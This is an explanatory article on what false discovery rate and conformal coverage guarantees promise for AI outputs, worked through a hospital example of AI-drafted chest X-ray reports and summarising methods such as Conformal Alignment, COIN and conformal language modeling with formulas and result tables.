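# What false discovery rate guarantees do and do not promise for deployed model outputs

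## What kind of promise is a false discovery rate or coverage guarantee?

A false discovery rate guarantee is a statistical promise that, on average, at most a stated share of a group of approved items is wrong. A coverage guarantee is a promise that a list or range of candidate answers contains the correct one with at least a stated probability. Statisticians developed both for ordinary data analysis, and researchers now attach them to the outputs of AI systems. They are attractive because they can hold for any model, including one whose inner workings nobody understands, and need only a moderate number of past cases to set up. But both are promises about averages, and readers can easily mistake "at most 5% wrong" for a promise about the particular outputs they are looking at.

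Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft its chest X-ray reports, which is close to current practice. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan et al., 2026) linked such drafting, together with AI-sorted worklists, to substantially shorter reporting times in Singapore. In a South Korean study, seven thoracic radiologists found more than 85% of AI-written reports acceptable, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*. If 85% of the hospital's 500 waiting drafts are acceptable, 425 are fit to use and 75 are not, but nobody knows which. A selection procedure labelled "FDR at most 5%" releases some of the drafts to the treating doctors and holds back the rest for a radiologist.

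### The terms, applied to 500 reports

Any percentage in a guarantee is a percentage of errors, and someone has to decide beforehand what counts as an error. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) tests a selection procedure on real chest X-rays, using software that reduces each report to 14 yes-or-no findings. A draft report counts as acceptable if at least 12 of the 14 match the radiologist's own report, so an acceptable draft can still differ on two findings.

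The hospital then needs a *calibration set* of past X-rays that were not used to train the model, each with a trusted report from a radiologist. By comparing the model's drafts with these reports, the hospital can check how often drafts with a given confidence score were wrong and set the minimum score for release accordingly. Suppose the set contains 1,000 X-rays.

Carrying that experience over to the new drafts requires *exchangeability*. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe this informally as the property that a sequence is equally likely to appear in any order. Write $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ for the calibration cases and $Z_{n+1},\dots,Z_{n+m}$ for the new ones, here with $n=1000$ and $m=500$. The cases are exchangeable if, for every reordering $\sigma$ of the indices,

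$$(Z_1,\dots,Z_{n+m}) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n+m)}),$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same joint distribution as". If someone removed the dates from all 1,500 files, nothing in them would help to tell old from new. Independent draws from one stable patient population meet this condition. A new scanner, or a wave of influenza that began after the hospital collected its calibration cases, breaks it. Statisticians call such a difference *distribution shift*.

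Now let $R$ be the number of drafts that the procedure releases and $V$ the number of those that are wrong. The *false discovery proportion* of the batch is

$$\mathrm{FDP} = \frac{V}{\max(R,1)}.$$

If 12 of 300 released drafts contain errors, the FDP is 4%. The maximum in the denominator makes the FDP zero on a day without releases. The hospital never sees the FDP in ordinary use, since finding $V$ would require a radiologist to read every released draft.

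The *false discovery rate* is the expected value of that proportion over repeated draws of the data, calibration cases and new cases alike, and the guarantee is

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FDP}] \le \alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the *target level*, 0.05 in the example, which the hospital fixes before it looks at the batch. Sources define "false discovery rate" differently. *A comprehensive survey of error measures for evaluating binary decision making* defines it as false positives divided by all positives in a single table of results, which is the FDP of one batch. A vendor who measured "an FDR of 4%" on one test set may therefore have no guarantee.

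The FDP is one minus the precision, as Song, Jin and Candès (2026) note in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*. Precision is the machine-learning term for the share of positive calls that are correct. The medical equivalent is the positive predictive value, the share of people with a positive test who have the disease. Releasing a draft corresponds to a positive test, and being acceptable corresponds to having the disease. The FDR is therefore one minus the expected precision of the released drafts, if a day without releases counts as having a precision of one.

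The comparison is useful because doctors already know how misleading predictive values can be. Wason and Robertson (2020), in *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials*, imagine 100 ineffective treatments and five effective ones, each in a trial with a 5% false positive rate and 80% power. On average, five ineffective treatments and four effective ones pass, so only four in nine of the treatments that pass work. Similarly, when a fixed check screens draft reports, the share of errors among those it passes depends on how many drafts were good to begin with. Suppose the check passes 80% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones. If 425 of 500 drafts are good, it passes 340 good drafts and seven or eight bad ones, an error share of about 2%. If only 250 are good, it passes 200 good drafts and 25 bad ones, and the error share rises to 11%. An FDR procedure sets its threshold to limit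 the error share itself, so a weaker drafting model leads to fewer releases but the same bound on the share of errors among them.

A 5% FDR guarantee does not promise that any drafts will be released, because a procedure that holds back every draft has an FDR of zero and satisfies the guarantee. Statisticians therefore separately report *power*, the expected share of acceptable drafts that the procedure releases.

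Coverage belongs to a different kind of output. Instead of one diagnosis the system returns a *prediction set*, for instance "pneumonia or heart failure" for an image on which it cannot separate the two. *Coverage* is the probability that the set contains the correct answer. For the standard method, and leaving ties between scores aside, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give bounds on both sides:

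$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \mathbb{P}\big(Y\in C(X)\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where $X$ is the new image, $Y$ the correct diagnosis and $C(X)$ the set. At $\alpha=0.1$ with 1,000 calibration cases, coverage lies between 90% and 90.1%. This is true even of a useless model, whose sets simply grow until they contain most of the possible diagnoses. Whether the sets are any help to a doctor depends on their size, which the guarantee leaves open.

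Coverage also counts every patient, whereas the FDR counts only the released drafts. Gui and colleagues point out that a coverage guarantee does not extend to selected cases. If doctors act only on sets that contain a single diagnosis, more than 10% of those sets may be wrong even though coverage over all patients is 90%.

### Where the two guarantees came from

The word "discovery" comes from hypothesis testing. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) follows the statistician Sorić in calling a rejected null hypothesis a discovery. For each X-ray draft, the null hypothesis is "this draft is not acceptable", and releasing the draft amounts to rejecting it. The classical methods of the time limited the *familywise error rate*, $\mathbb{P}(V\ge 1)$, which is the probability of at least one false discovery among all the tests. This limit is hard to meet when there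 are many tests. The simplest way to meet it at the 5% level across 500 drafts is to test each draft at a level of one in 10,000, and few drafts would pass.

Benjamini and Hochberg argued that researchers often did not need the strictness of familywise error control, because a few errors among many correct findings need not overturn the overall conclusion. They reanalyzed a family of 15 comparisons from a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The familywise rule supported three findings. Their own rule, at an FDR of 5%, supported those three and a fourth, the reduction in deaths. They also gave the example of screening chemicals for drug development, where later testing eliminates the false leads and an error mostly wastes effort. A hospital that releases reports without a second reading has no such later check, so the original argument for the laxer standard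 does not automatically apply there.

They also explained why they settled for an expected value. Controlling the proportion in every batch would be best, they wrote, but no procedure that ever releases anything can do it. If all 500 drafts in a batch are bad, releasing even one makes the FDP 100%. A procedure can make this rare, because when every draft is bad, an FDR of at most 5% means that it releases anything in at most 5% of such batches.

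Conformal prediction, the usual source of coverage guarantees, has a separate history. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed it between 1996 and 1999. Angelopoulos and Bates trace its roots to Vovk's student years in Moscow under Andrey Kolmogorov, when the two were interested in what makes a finite sequence look random. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in 2003. Interest among statisticians and machine-learning researchers grew rapidly only in the last ten years or so, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). Gui and colleagues combine conformal prediction with false discovery rate control to select their X-ray reports, turning calibration scores into p-values and applying Benjamini and Hochberg's rule to them.

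### What "at most 5%" averages over

The label on the hospital's procedure contains four averages, and each of them can hide something a doctor or patient would want to know.

The false discovery proportion (FDP) is an average over the draft reports released in a batch. It counts every wrong draft as one error, whether the draft misses a collapsed lung or an old rib fracture. It also combines drafts that barely passed the release threshold with drafts that passed easily. If 15 of 300 released drafts are wrong, the FDP is 5%, but there could be one error among the 200 highest-scoring drafts and 14 among the remaining 100.

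Then there is the average over batches. Proportions of 2%, 4% and 8% on three days have a mean below 5%, and the doctors who worked on the third day still received too many bad reports. Song and colleagues put the objection bluntly: an average over repetitions of a study may be little comfort to people who have only the one study. How this average weights the days also matters. Days without releases enter as zeros, so that

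$$\mathrm{FDR}=\mathbb{P}(R>0)\cdot\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FDP}\mid R>0].$$

If the procedure releases nothing on half of all days, the false discovery proportion (FDP) on the other days can average 10% and a 5% false discovery rate label is still correct. The average also gives small batches the same weight as large ones. If a quiet day has 20 releases with no errors and a busy day has 380 releases with 38 errors, the mean of the two proportions is 5%, but 9.5% of all the released reports are wrong.

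The average over calibration sets is easier to overlook, because a hospital typically collects one set and uses it for months. A different draw of 1,000 past cases would have produced a different threshold. For prediction sets, the resulting variation in coverage is known exactly when cases are independent and scores have no ties. At a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about three percentage points with 100 calibration cases and about one point with 1,000. Angelopoulos and Bates give 88% to 92% as the typical range for 1,000 cases. Day-to-day variation averages out over a year, but the error from an unlucky threshold does not, because it shifts every day's coverage in the same direction.

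Finally, the guarantee averages over groups of people. Suppose 285 of the 300 released reports concern adults and the other 15 concern infants. If every adult report is right and every infant report is wrong, the FDP is still 5%. Angelopoulos and Bates give a similar example for coverage. If group A makes up 90% of the population and group B 10%, sets that always contain the right answer for A and never for B have 90% coverage.

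### Marginal and conditional guarantees

A guarantee that averages over all cases is *marginal*. One that holds given stated facts about the case, such as the patient's age, is *conditional*. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, set out the two versions for a prediction interval $C$, built from $n$ past patients and applied to patient $n+1$. The marginal version is

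$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

and the conditional version is

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\mid X_{n+1}=x\big)\ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{for almost all } x.$$

Their example is a doctor who tells a patient that, given the patient's age, family history and symptoms, a drug should lower blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. With a marginal guarantee at $\alpha=0.05$, the doctor's statements are right at least 95% of the time across all the patients who might walk in. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as that group is at most 5% of patients and coverage among older patients is high enough to compensate. If 4% of patients were under 25, coverage of just under 99% among everyone else would bring the total to 95%. The doctor's wording can also mislead, because "based on your age" sounds like a conditional statement when the 95% guarantee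 is marginal.

The conditional version rules this out, since the 95% must hold at each value of $x$, for a 22-year-old with a given history as much as for anyone else. But in both formulas the probability also averages over the past patients whose data determine the interval's width, so an unlucky calibration set remains possible. Barber and colleagues regard the marginal version as insufficient for practical purposes. A patient would want the conditional version, because accurate predictions for other people don't help someone whose own prediction is wrong. However, without further assumptions about the population, no method can provide it with usefully narrow intervals when features such as age or blood pressure vary continuously.

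## How is a batch of outputs certified at a chosen false discovery rate?

Conformal Alignment, the method that Gui and colleagues tried on chest X-rays, ranks new outputs by how likely they are to be acceptable and uses past cases to set a cutoff. It *certifies* (approves for use) the outputs above the cutoff and leaves the rest to a human reviewer. It doesn't change the outputs or the model that produced them. Its statistical core comes from *conformal selection*, which Jin and Candès developed in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) for tasks such as shortlisting drug candidates.

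Jin and Candès also showed that a coverage guarantee can allow a high false discovery rate among selected outputs. Using a dataset of molecules screened against an HIV target, only 3% of which were active, they built prediction sets with 90% coverage and selected the molecules whose set contained only "active". About 80% of the selected molecules were inactive, and even at 99% coverage more than 35% were. Coverage still held over all the molecules because most sets contained both labels, and so always included the true one.

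### Turning past cases into p-values

The hospital from the earlier example starts with X-rays for which it has both the model's draft and a radiologist's report. It compares the two and gives each draft an alignment score $A_i$. The hospital fixes a cutoff $c$ in advance, and a draft is unacceptable if $A_i\le c$. In the X-ray experiment, the score is 1 for an acceptable draft and 0 for an unacceptable one, with $c=0$.

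New drafts come without a radiologist's report, so the hospital has to predict their scores. It splits the past cases at random, using one part to train a predictor and keeping the other as the calibration set. The predictor can be as simple as a logistic regression, and its inputs mostly measure consistency. Gui and colleagues had the model write ten reports for each X-ray and measured how similar they were, on the theory that the model is more likely to be wrong when its reports differ.

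For each new draft $j$, the hospital counts the calibration drafts that turned out to be unacceptable although the predictor had rated them at least as highly. With $n$ calibration cases and predicted scores $\hat A$, the *conformal p-value* is

$$p_j=\frac{1+\#\{i\le n:\ A_i\le c,\ \hat A_i\ge \hat A_{n+j}\}}{n+1}.$$

A small p-value means that few bad drafts in the calibration set looked as good as this one. Acceptable calibration drafts count only in the denominator, so a model that rarely makes mistakes gets small p-values for nearly all its drafts.

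This is not quite the p-value of a statistics textbook. A textbook p-value falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true, which here would mean among unacceptable drafts. The conformal p-value satisfies a weaker condition about two things happening together:

$$\mathbb{P}(p_j\le t \ \text{ and } \ A_{n+j}\le c)\le t .$$

Jin and Candès construct a case in which more than 9% of the unacceptable items get a p-value of 0.05 or less. The weaker condition is still enough to control the false discovery rate.

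### The Benjamini-Hochberg step

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ new p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(m)}$, and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{\alpha k}{m}.$$

It then certifies the $k$ drafts with the smallest p-values. If no $k$ qualifies, it certifies nothing.

Suppose the hospital has 99 calibration drafts and five new ones, and sets $\alpha=0.1$.

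| New draft | Unacceptable calibration drafts ranked above it | p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | certified |
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | certified |
| 3 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | certified |
| 4 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.08 | certified |
| 5 | 29 | 0.30 | 0.10 | held back |

The condition $p_{(k)}\le\alpha k/m$ can be rearranged as $m\,p_{(k)}/k\le\alpha$, where the left side estimates the share of errors among the top $k$ drafts. In the example, seven bad calibration drafts ranked above draft 4, and adding one for caution gives eight in 100. At that rate, five new drafts should include 0.4 bad ones that rank this high, so the estimated share of errors among the top four is 0.4/4, or 10%.

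Whether a draft passes also depends on the other drafts in the batch. If draft 3 were weaker and ranked below eight unacceptable calibration drafts, its p-value would be 0.09, and the sorted list would be 0.01, 0.02, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.30. The third and fourth values would both exceed their limits, so the procedure would certify only two drafts. Draft 4 would lose its approval even though its text and X-ray had not changed.

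### Why exchangeability is enough

The theorem that Gui and colleagues adapt from Jin and Candès guarantees $\mathrm{FDR}\le\alpha$ for any sample size, any model and any predictor. It requires each new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, given the other new cases. It also has the technical conditions that the predicted scores are bounded and have no ties, and adding a little random noise breaks any ties. Independent draws meet the exchangeability condition, and so does a random sample from an archive. If the hospital has 1,500 unread X-rays, picks 1,000 at random for radiologists to read and calibrates on those, the other 500 qualify as new cases.

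To see why this works, suppose we pool the 99 calibration drafts with one new draft and rank the unacceptable ones by predicted score, highest first. The new draft can be unacceptable and have a p-value of at most 0.08 only if it ranks in the top eight. Under exchangeability, the new draft is equally likely to be any of the 100, so the probability of this is at most 8%, regardless of how good the predictor is.

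For a whole batch, let $R$ be the number of certified drafts. Each unacceptable draft among them adds $1/R$ to the false discovery proportion. A certified draft has a p-value of at most $\alpha R/m$, and the probability that a given draft is both unacceptable and below that value is at most $\alpha R/m$. Each new draft therefore contributes at most

$$\frac{\alpha R}{m}\cdot\frac1R=\frac{\alpha}{m}$$

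to the expected proportion, and the $m$ drafts together contribute at most $\alpha$.

This calculation treats $R$ as a fixed number, but $R$ depends on the same calibration data as the p-values. The full proof handles this dependence by pooling draft $j$ with the $n$ calibration drafts. Whenever draft $j$ is unacceptable and certified, the pool and the other new drafts determine $R$, regardless of which member of the pool is the new one. Draft $j$ is then still equally likely to be any member of the pool, so the bound of $\alpha/m$ still holds.

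The proof no longer holds if the hospital trains the predictor on the calibration cases, because the new drafts are then not interchangeable with them. Jin and Candès also warn against using the calibration data to choose the cutoff for acceptability. If a hospital first requires 13 matching findings, sees that almost nothing passes and lowers the cutoff to 12, it loses the guarantee unless it calibrates again on fresh cases. Distribution shift also breaks the guarantee.

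### The price of a small calibration set

No p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. The procedure can therefore certify $k$ drafts only if

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{m}{\alpha(n+1)}.$$

With 99 calibration cases, 500 new drafts and $\alpha=0.05$, the right side is 100, so the hospital gets either at least 100 certified drafts or none. Exactly 100 is possible only if all of them outrank every unacceptable draft in the calibration set. If one unacceptable calibration draft ranks above the lowest-ranked certified draft, the minimum rises to 200. Processing the drafts in smaller batches doesn't help, because the minimum is a fifth of the batch whatever its size. With 1,000 calibration cases, the minimum falls to 10 drafts out of 500.

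Lowering the target from 5% to 0.5% requires about ten times as many calibration cases for the same minimum. Having that many cases is necessary but not sufficient, because a real calibration set usually contains some bad drafts with high predicted scores, which raise the requirement further.

### What the experiments found

Gui and colleagues ran the procedure 500 times on each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions), CoQA (questions about a given passage) and MIMIC-CXR (hospital chest X-rays with radiologists' reports). They used reference sets of 100, 500 and 2,000 cases. In the question-answering runs, they used 70% of each set to build the predictor, which left 30, 150 or 600 cases for calibration. With a 5% target and 500 new answers per run, the minimum number of certified answers under the formula above is 323 for the smallest reference set and 17 for the largest.

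The average error share stayed at or below the target throughout, but power varied far more. On TriviaQA with $\alpha=0.05$, power was about 0.5 for LLaMA-2-13B-chat, which got no more than a quarter of the questions wrong, and close to zero for OPT-13B, which got roughly half wrong. Power was lower for the X-ray reports than for the questions, and about 500 reference cases were enough to get most of the achievable power.

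The Conformal Alignment experiments also tested a shortcut that many developers would try first: asking the language model for the probability that its own answer was true, and releasing the answer if this was at least $1-\alpha$. The released answers contained more errors than the target allowed, because the model was overconfident. The shortcut also found fewer of the correct answers than Conformal Alignment did. Agreement among repeated answers was a much better guide to correctness than the probability the model gave.

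These models are old. OPT-13B dates from 2022 and LLaMA-2 from 2023, and the X-ray reports came from a small image model joined to GPT-2. The model's age affects the power figures but not the theorem. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides a more recent test. It covers *selective auto-labelling*, in which a model labels a dataset and humans label only the items that the procedure holds back. The paper describes its rule as Benjamini-Hochberg with a correction factor, but multiplying out the factor gives the Conformal Alignment rule, apart from a random tie-break. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs on medical exam questions (MedMCQA), competition mathematics (MATH) and programming tasks (HumanEval+).

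| Task and model | Wrong if all released | Target | FDR achieved | Power | Share released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 10% | 9.9% | 51.7% | 38.3% |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.1-70B | 28.9% | 10% | 9.9% | 70.0% | 55.2% |
| MATH level 5, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 6.0% | 5% | 4.7% | 51.4% | 51.3% |
| MATH level 5, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4.3% | 5% | 4.1% | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 2.3% | 5% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |

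All of these are open models from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. The lower rows suggest what happens as models improve. Once the overall error rate is below the target, the procedure can approve nearly everything and still meet the guarantee. The 5% label on the HumanEval+ answers is correct, but nothing was filtered out, so a user would be wrong to expect the certified answers to be better than the model's usual ones. Filtering the outputs of a model that is wrong 2% of the time requires a target below 2%, which takes more calibration data.

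In the DeepSeek row, the procedure held back about half of the answers, yet the error share barely fell, so the uncertainty score evidently separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. The published averages imply that about 5.7% of the released answers, pooled over all runs, were wrong. That is above the 5% target but does not violate the guarantee, because the false discovery rate weights every run equally. The pooled figure estimates the *marginal false discovery rate*, $\mathbb{E}[V]/\mathbb{E}[R]$, where $V$ is the number of wrong outputs among the $R$ released.

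Huang and colleagues' results also show that the unusual p-value helps when errors are rare. They compared it with plain Benjamini-Hochberg using textbook p-values, which rank a new answer against only the wrong calibration answers and divide by their number. On a 500-problem MATH set, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct was wrong 6.6% of the time, power was 94.8% with the conformal version and 0.1% with the textbook one. So few calibration answers were wrong that hardly any textbook p-value could be small enough. The conformal version accounts for the rarity of errors by dividing by the size of the whole calibration set.

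Human review of the held-back outputs can also raise power. *ACS* (Gui, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recasts the procedure as a screening process that removes the least promising output, estimates the share of errors among the rest, and repeats until the estimate reaches the target. If a radiologist reads each draft as it is removed, the hospital can retrain the predictor on that verdict and reorder the remaining drafts. The guarantee still holds as long as each reordering uses only information permitted at that stage, such as the labels of cases already removed. In the paper's tests, which still used OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, this helped most when labelled cases were scarce. The radiologist must work alongside the screening, because verdicts that arrive a day later cannot change the batch.

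### What "acceptable" meant

The guarantee covers whatever the calibration labels measure. In the question-answering experiments, Gui and colleagues counted an answer as acceptable if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.3. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. If the reference answer is "the Battle of Hastings in 1066" and the model writes "the Battle of Stamford Bridge in 1066", five words match in order and the score is about 0.77, so the answer is accepted even though it names the wrong battle. ROUGE-L can also reject a correct answer, since "USA" shares no words with "the United States of America" and scores zero.

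The X-ray criterion has similar gaps, because it allows any two of the 14 labels to be wrong. The labelling software, CheXbert, can mark a finding as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned, but the experiment merged the last three. A draft that doesn't mention a collapsed lung therefore counts the same as one that rules it out. If the radiologist recorded a collapsed lung and nothing else, a draft that calls the X-ray normal can still pass. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert scores can differ from human judgment and suggest repeating the work with human labels.

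Suppose the hospital certifies 300 drafts and 15 of them, or 5%, fail the automatic criterion. If radiologists would also reject 8% of the 285 that pass, another 23 drafts are bad and the true error share is close to 13%. The theorem still holds, because it concerns only the automatic criterion. In general, the false discovery rate by the radiologists' standard is at most $\alpha$ plus the expected share of certified drafts that pass the automatic criterion but that a radiologist would reject. A hospital can estimate that second term by having radiologists check a random sample of certified drafts.

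Lu, Chi and Zhang (2026), in *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions*, study a harder version of the problem. They want to certify predictions of how much a treatment helps patients with given characteristics. Nobody can observe the true effect, because each patient either receives the treatment or doesn't, so every calibration label has to come from an estimate. If $\Delta$ is the share of calibration cases with the wrong label, they show that no p-value moves by more than $\Delta$, and they derive the bound

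$$\mathrm{FDR}\le\alpha+m\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta].$$

The factor $m$ makes this bound very weak for large batches. With 500 new drafts, an average of one wrong label per 1,000 calibration cases raises the bound from 5% to 55%. By the paper's rough estimate, the extra term becomes negligible only when the calibration set is much larger than $m^2\log m$, which is about 1.5 million cases for a batch of 500. The main theorem therefore guarantees control only in the limit of large samples, although the error share stayed near or below the target in most of the paper's simulations.

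The bound describes a worst case, and the actual effect depends on the direction of the labelling mistakes. Labelling a bad calibration draft as acceptable removes it from the count, which makes the p-value of every draft ranked below it too low. Labelling an acceptable draft as bad raises p-values and only reduces power. A hospital that can't afford perfect labels should therefore prefer a criterion that is too strict.

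In *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues try to fix the criterion for correctness. Their method, SGen, counts a generated answer as correct if the reference answer follows logically from it, so different wordings of the same fact can pass. Humans label some of the answers and software labels the rest, and the final error guarantee includes a bound on the software's mistakes. However, a true answer followed by an invented detail can also pass, because it still implies the reference answer.

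### Setting one threshold in advance

Benjamini-Hochberg needs a batch because its cutoff depends on all the new p-values. A chatbot that answers one question at a time has no natural batch. SGen and several related methods instead use the calibration data to fix a single threshold, and the model answers only when its uncertainty is below that threshold.

*COIN*, by Wang, Duan and colleagues, chooses a threshold using a classical confidence bound. For each candidate threshold, it counts how many calibration answers pass and how many of those are wrong. Suppose the target is 5%, and 200 answers pass, of which four are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be higher. The Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact bound for proportions, puts the true rate below about 4.5% with 95% confidence, so the threshold qualifies. COIN looks for the most permissive threshold that qualifies.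 With no errors, meeting a 5% target at this confidence level takes at least 59 passing calibration answers.

The resulting guarantee covers the marginal false discovery rate, which is the long-run share of wrong answers among those given, and it holds with a stated probability over the draw of the calibration set. The probability that an unlucky calibration set causes a violation is therefore small and known. Conformal Alignment instead controls the ordinary false discovery rate, which averages over lucky and unlucky calibration sets.

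When many thresholds are tried, one may look good by chance. Wang and colleagues don't correct for this and rely on the error rate rising with the threshold, which they describe as typical. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, don't need that assumption. They fix a list of $K$ thresholds beforehand and allow each a failure probability of $\delta/K$, so the total is at most $\delta$. If no threshold qualifies, their method reports that the target is unattainable. An implementation should follow the theorem rather than the paper's pseudocode, which tries every observed score without the correction.

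It is still unclear which approach releases more good answers. Wang and colleagues report that COIN has higher power than Conformal Alignment, and they attribute this to the Benjamini-Hochberg step rejecting many correct answers. Huang and colleagues found the reverse for SGR, an earlier threshold method with a high-confidence guarantee. SGR released about 43% of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's answers on the 500-problem MATH set, compared with 95% for their own rule. For the same uncertainty score and target, a high-confidence guarantee requires a safety margin that an average guarantee does not. COIN's advantage therefore probably has another source, perhaps its use of a ready-made uncertainty score, which leaves all the labelled cases for calibration. The margin may also be shrinking, since *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes LEC, a successor to COIN, as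 less conservative.

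## What does a coverage guarantee promise about a language model's answer?

Conformal Alignment and COIN either release a model's answer or withhold it. Methods with a coverage guarantee return something for every question, but make the output less specific when the model is uncertain. On a multiple-choice question, the user may get two options instead of one. For open-ended text, the user gets several drafts to choose from, or one draft with its doubtful claims removed. A "90%" label refers to a different event in each case.

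### Split conformal prediction

Most of these methods build on *split conformal prediction*, which computes a threshold from a calibration set. Suppose a model assigns a probability to each option of a multiple-choice question. A tester has nine calibration questions with known answers and wants 80% coverage.

The tester first gives each calibration question a score that is high when the model did badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a question on which the correct option got 95% has a score of 0.05. Suppose the nine scores, in order, are

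$$0.05,\ 0.10,\ 0.15,\ 0.20,\ 0.30,\ 0.40,\ 0.55,\ 0.70,\ 0.90.$$

The threshold is the calibration score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean "round up". Here the rank is $10\times 0.8=8$, and the eighth smallest score is 0.70.

For a new question, the prediction set contains every option whose score is at most 0.70, that is, whose probability is at least 30%. If the model gives A 55%, B 35%, C 7% and D 3%, the set is {A, B}. If it gives A 95%, the set is {A}. If it gives the four options 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%, the set is empty, so it must miss the correct answer. Angelopoulos and Bates describe another score that handles such questions better by adding up the probabilities from the most likely option down to the correct one. With this score, the set is large when the probabilities are spread out, and a small adjustment rules out empty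 sets.

The proof of coverage uses the same rank argument as the conformal p-value. The set contains the correct answer exactly when that answer's score is no higher than the eighth smallest calibration score. In the pool of ten scores, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, leaving ties aside, and the set succeeds for ranks one to eight, so coverage is 8/10. In general,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y\in C(X)\big)=\frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

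With nine calibration questions, 95% coverage requires the tenth smallest score. There are only nine scores, so the method returns every option.

### Sets of options in multiple-choice questions

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on a language model in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*. They used LLaMA-13B and 16 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options each. For each subject, they averaged the model's probabilities over ten prompts, then randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. Average coverage reached the 90% target in all 16 subjects. The average prediction set contained 2.4 options in marketing and 3.7 in formal logic.

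The formal logic sets were about as informative as sets chosen at random, without reading the question. Including each of the four options with 90% probability would also give 90% coverage, with an average of 3.6 options per set.

The threshold did not always transfer between subjects. When Kumar and colleagues calibrated it on high school computer science and tested it on business ethics, coverage fell to about 83%.

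A different problem arises when a model's accuracy exceeds the coverage target. Suppose a model's first choice is right 97% of the time and the user asks for 90% coverage. With many calibration questions and no ties, the simple score gives coverage very close to 90%. Every non-empty set contains the model's first choice, so the method can only get down to 90% by returning empty sets for about 7% of all questions even though the first choice was right. The sets add nothing to the model's first choice unless the target is higher than the model's accuracy.

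Later work has changed how options are scored and how the sets are used. *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025) scores each option by how often the model chooses it when asked repeatedly, which works even if the provider hides the model's probabilities. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) asks the model the question again with only the options in the set. The user then gets a single answer, but the coverage guarantee applies only to the set. The model can still choose a wrong option from the set, and it cannot choose the correct one if pruning removed it. With sets that have 90% coverage, final accuracy therefore cannot exceed about 90%.

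### Several drafts, at least one of them acceptable

Nobody can list all possible X-ray reports and score each one, so Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, sample drafts from the model one at a time and calibrate the rule for when to stop. Their procedure discards a draft if its estimated quality is too low or it resembles an earlier draft too closely. It stops when a confidence score for the collection passes a threshold, or when it reaches a maximum number of drafts.

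Three thresholds therefore need values: one for quality, one for similarity and one for stopping. For each candidate combination, the developers count the calibration prompts for which the collection contained no acceptable draft, and test whether the true failure rate could still be above the tolerated rate $\varepsilon$. They correct for the number of combinations they try. Among the combinations that pass, they choose one that gives small collections and wastes few drafts. The resulting guarantee has two levels:

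$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\mathbb{P}\big(\text{some draft in } C(X) \text{ is acceptable}\mid \text{calibration set}\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon\Big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, there is at most a 5% chance of drawing a calibration set that leads to a failure rate above 10% on future prompts. Like COIN's guarantee, this is stronger than a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets. It requires independent draws from one population, a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

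The guarantee can hold even if most of the drafts are bad. Suppose each draft has a 30% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. The chance that $k$ drafts are all bad is $0.7^k$, which first falls below 10% at $k=7$. The user then receives seven drafts, of which about two are acceptable on average, with no indication of which ones. On some real prompts, the model may never write an acceptable draft. If it fails to write one within the permitted number of attempts on 15% of prompts, 90% coverage is impossible, and the procedure should report that it found no valid setting.

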